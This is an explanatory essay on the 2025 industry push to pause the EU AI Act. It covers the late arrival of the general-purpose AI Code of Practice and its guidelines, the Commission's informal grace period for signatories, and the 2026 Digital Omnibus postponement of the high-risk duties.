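On 5 June 2025, EU ministers discussed whether to pause the AI Act. A Czech deputy minister proposed postponing every part that did not yet apply by two years, according to *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Spain's digital minister disagreed, saying the task was "synchronizing our clocks". Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the EU should not rule out postponing some parts if standards and guidelines were late.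 Poland's deputy digital minister told MLex that any delay in enforcement should depend on the completion of the compliance tools, including the Code. Later that month, Sweden's Ulf Kristersson became the first head of government to call for a pause, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025).

Google made the smallest of industry's requests. Kroet (2025), in *Commission mulls offering companies signing AI Code compliance grace period*, reported that on 27 June the company asked a member of Virkkunen's staff about grace periods for the Code and the Commission's guidelines, because both would come out "only days ahead of their applicability". In *AI Act* (2025), a statement timed for an EU summit on 26 June, the technology lobby group CCIA Europe asked for a "fair compliance window" and a pause, with no end date, for as long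 as the necessary standards were missing.

On 30 June a group of startup founders and investors published an open letter calling for a pause. Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, told Sifted that Kristersson's stand had inspired him to draft it (*Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout*, 2025). The signatories called the Code incomplete and wrote that companies "cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form".

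The best-known request followed on 3 July, when the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition of European companies led by the investment firm General Catalyst, asked the Commission to propose a two-year "clock-stop". The pause would cover the GPAI duties due in August 2025 and the duties due in August 2026 for high-risk AI systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, education and policing.

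Reports differ on how many people signed the letter. SiliconANGLE's *Europe's biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU's landmark AI Act* (2025) gives the Financial Times' figure of 44 chief executives, Reuters' *Will the EU delay enforcing its AI Act?* (2025) gives 45 companies, and AFP's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* gives 46 executives. Pinsent Masons gave 50. The initiative's website now lists 58 names, five of them from trade associations, so some people probably signed after the first reports. About 45 is a fair figure for the day the letter came out.

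Few of the signatories were GPAI providers. Airbus, Carrefour and Lufthansa mainly use AI in their own businesses, so the high-risk rules probably mattered more to them than the Code did. Mistral and Black Forest Labs do develop GPAI models, and both later signed the Code.

### What companies already knew

Caroli and Uuk (2025) gave the fullest reply in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, published hours before the Code. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which took part in the drafting and wanted strong rules. Caroli and Uuk argued that the duties came from Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act, which companies had been able to read since mid-2024. The EU's Official Journal published the Act on 12 July 2024, more than a year before the duties applied.

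This reply is strong for some duties, because a provider did not need the Code to start recording how it trained and tested a model, or to write a copyright policy. Much of the information for those records is easiest to collect during training, so a company that waited for the Code before keeping any took a risk.

This argument is weaker where the Act is vague, for example on how to evaluate a model. The public drafts reduced this uncertainty but did not remove it, because the text was still changing.

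Caroli and Uuk also pointed out that the Code was optional. But companies that did not sign might still have to compare their own measures with the Code's, and they could not do that before 10 July either.

Their point about fines is better, because the Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026. A provider that fell short in the autumn of 2025 therefore had time to correct its mistakes. But the law firm Jones Day warned in *European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that private lawsuits over non-compliance were still possible before regulatory enforcement began.

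Many of the largest developers also had a head start. They had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and had published safety frameworks before the Paris AI summit of February 2025. According to Caroli and Uuk, even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for these developers, acknowledged that the Code largely matched existing best practice. But the frameworks helped mainly with Article 55. Caroli and Uuk conceded that companies' published documents were less complete on transparency and copyright, but thought any provider could manage those duties.

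### What arrived after the Code

Companies had a stronger complaint about two other documents. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice compliance tools published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025), a guide by the law firm Bristows, gives their dates.

| Document | Date in 2025 | Days before the duties applied | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final Code | 10 July | 23 | Shows one way to comply |
| Commission guidelines | 18 July | 15 | Explain which models and companies the rules cover |
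| Training-data template | 24 July | 9 | Sets the form of the mandatory public summary |

The template is the clearest case of companies getting too little time, because even those that reject the Code have to use it. Providers could guess most of its contents from a draft the Commission had released earlier in the year, but they had nine days to work with the final version.

When the Code was published, CCIA Europe complained that the guidelines meant to accompany it were still missing and that companies were "left in the dark". The complaint about the guidelines was fair, since some companies still could not tell whether the rules covered them. Even after the guidelines were published, Jones Day found it unclear whether fines for a new model derived from an older one could start in 2026 or only in 2027.

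The duty to notify the Commission of models with systemic risk began almost at once. Providers have two weeks to do so after learning that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, and Bristows reported that the AI Office expected the first notifications by 16 August.

The short notice mattered only for new models, because providers of existing models had until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines also did not require those providers to retrain old models or make them "unlearn" data where this was impossible. If information about past training data was missing or too burdensome to recover, a provider could explain the gap in its copyright policy and public summary.

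### Small companies

Julia Elf, who co-founded a health company with Schildt and supported the founders' letter, told Sifted that the bigger companies "will probably be fine" because they could afford lawyers and compliance staff. She feared that startups would move elsewhere and that the market would become more concentrated. Small providers could not prepare the way large ones had, because they had no safety teams and often no framework to adapt.

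Most small providers had less to prepare, though, because the safety duties did not apply to them. The Code's documentation form is also fairly short. Bristows found that the recommended length for an answer never exceeds 400 words.

A company about to release its first model with systemic risk had the best case for more time, because it faced the hardest duties without an earlier compliance process to build on. The Commission accepted this in its guidelines and promised such companies "particular consideration." It also asked any provider that expected difficulties with a new model to tell the AI Office how and when it would comply.

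Alexandru Voica of the AI video company Synthesia made another argument to Sifted, that without a common baseline each member state would have to interpret the rules for itself. This is a poor argument for delaying the GPAI duties because the AI Office supervises GPAI models directly, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

### How long a fair delay would have been

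The Act's schedule allowed 92 days between the Code and the start of the duties, which is a rough measure of enough time. To restore that period, the EU would have had to move the application date to 10 October 2025, or to 24 October if the count starts with the template.

A two-year pause would have been more than ten times as long as the Code's 69-day delay. In their 3 July letter, the signatories gave a second reason for the pause, "further simplification of the new rules", so they wanted time for the EU to change the law as well as time for companies to comply with it. The Code's delay is not an argument for simpler rules, though one can favour them for other reasons.

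A long pause would also have had drawbacks. Caroli and Uuk argued that it would penalise companies that had prepared on time. In an open letter hosted by EDRi (2025), academics, experts and civil society organisations opposed reopening the AI Act or delaying it at all. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told IAPP that a delay was acceptable but that a long one would deprive the law of momentum.

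### What the Commission said in July

The Commission's public statements that week seemed to contradict each other. On 2 July Kroet reported that the Commission was considering a grace period for companies that signed the Code. On 3 July a spokesperson said the AI Board was discussing when to implement the Code, "with the end of 2025 being considered". On 4 July another spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, told reporters there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause".

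Regnier was talking about the law. *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (Foo, 2025) reported that he went on to refer to "legal deadlines established in a legal text" and listed the dates in the Act. IAPP's account adds that he left open a delay in implementing the Code until the end of 2025. Both positions could be true because the Code is voluntary, so the Commission could give signatories more time to carry it out without changing a date in the Act.

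Some press coverage confused the Code's implementation with its publication. The Reuters explainer of 3 July gave the end of 2025 as the date the Commission planned to publish the guidance. On the same day, Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules may apply* reported that the Commission would present the Code within days, that companies were expected to sign in August, and that the Code would probably take effect at the end of the year. The Commission published the Code a week later.

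Caroli and Uuk took the announcement to mean that signatories would have time to put the Code into practice before the AI Office took any action. They were roughly right, but in its questions and answers on the final Code, the Commission offered a full year of leniency instead of using the end-of-2025 date.

### Was the leniency a grace period?

The European Commission worded its promise to signatories in two slightly different ways. In its questions and answers, it wrote that the AI Office "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act" if they were slow to carry out some commitments. It was more cautious in its guidance on signing, where it wrote that the AI Office "will not necessarily" consider such companies to have broken their commitments under the Code, and made no promise about the Act itself.

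In its guidance on signing, the Commission also explained that the Code "was published only recently" and that some measures, such as those on cybersecurity, take time to put in place. This is the best evidence for industry's complaint, because the Commission itself accepted that signatories might not be able to do everything by 2 August.

Bristows aptly called the AI Office's leniency towards signatories an "informal grace period". A formal grace period postpones the date on which a duty takes effect, as the Act does for older models. Here, the duties still applied from 2 August 2025, and the AI Office told signatories how it intended to treat them. The leniency gave them no defence against a private lawsuit, and it depended on the AI Office believing that they were acting in good faith.

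This approach had a precedent. In June, before the Commission announced anything, the data protection lawyer Eduardo Ustaran told IAPP that regulators had shown "a degree of tolerance" after court rulings upset the rules on international data transfers. Companies knew what they had to do, and the authorities gave them time to comply.

The Commission had no power to fine anyone during that year, so the promise mainly reassured companies that incomplete compliance at the start would not count against them later.

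The late Code shortened every company's preparation time, but only signatories were explicitly promised leniency. Companies that refused to sign could ask the AI Office for understanding under the guidelines, but had no similar assurance. CCIA Europe nevertheless argued on 10 July that the Code put signatories at a disadvantage to non-signatories because its measures were too burdensome.

### Who signed

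The Commission announced the first signatories on 1 August 2025, the same day as its positive assessment of the Code. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) named Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them.

Meta announced on 18 July that it would not sign the code, as UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* records. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

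By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter. Meta was still not listed. The signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently.

The signatures suggest that most leading providers could accept the timetable. They don't prove that 23 days was enough, because the Commission had told companies they could sign first and finish the work later.

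### The 2026 amendments

The campaign to postpone the Act's deadlines eventually succeeded for high-risk systems. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, on 19 November 2025. The European Parliament voted on the package on 16 June 2026, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties were due to apply.

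White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Both postponements are shorter than the two years the chief executives had requested.

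The Digital Omnibus on AI did not change the compliance dates for general-purpose AI models. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, still lists 2 August 2025 for new models and 2 August 2027 for older ones. Article 56 also kept its May 2025 deadline for codes of practice, although the Commission now assesses the codes, taking "utmost account" of the AI Board's opinion.

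The different treatment fits the test Virkkunen set in June 2025, which was whether the compliance tools were ready. GPAI providers had the Code, the guidelines and the template by the end of July 2025. Many standards and guidelines for high-risk systems were still unfinished a year later, according to White & Case.

The Omnibus also shows how impractical the July 2025 request was for GPAI models. The EU needed more than eight months for the amendments even though it fast-tracked them, and the chief executives wrote their letter only 30 days before the GPAI duties applied.

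Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 as planned. The AI Office still prefers to start with the kind of technical talks it held with providers during the first year. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Office expects those talks to intensify and plans to use its formal powers when they are not enough.
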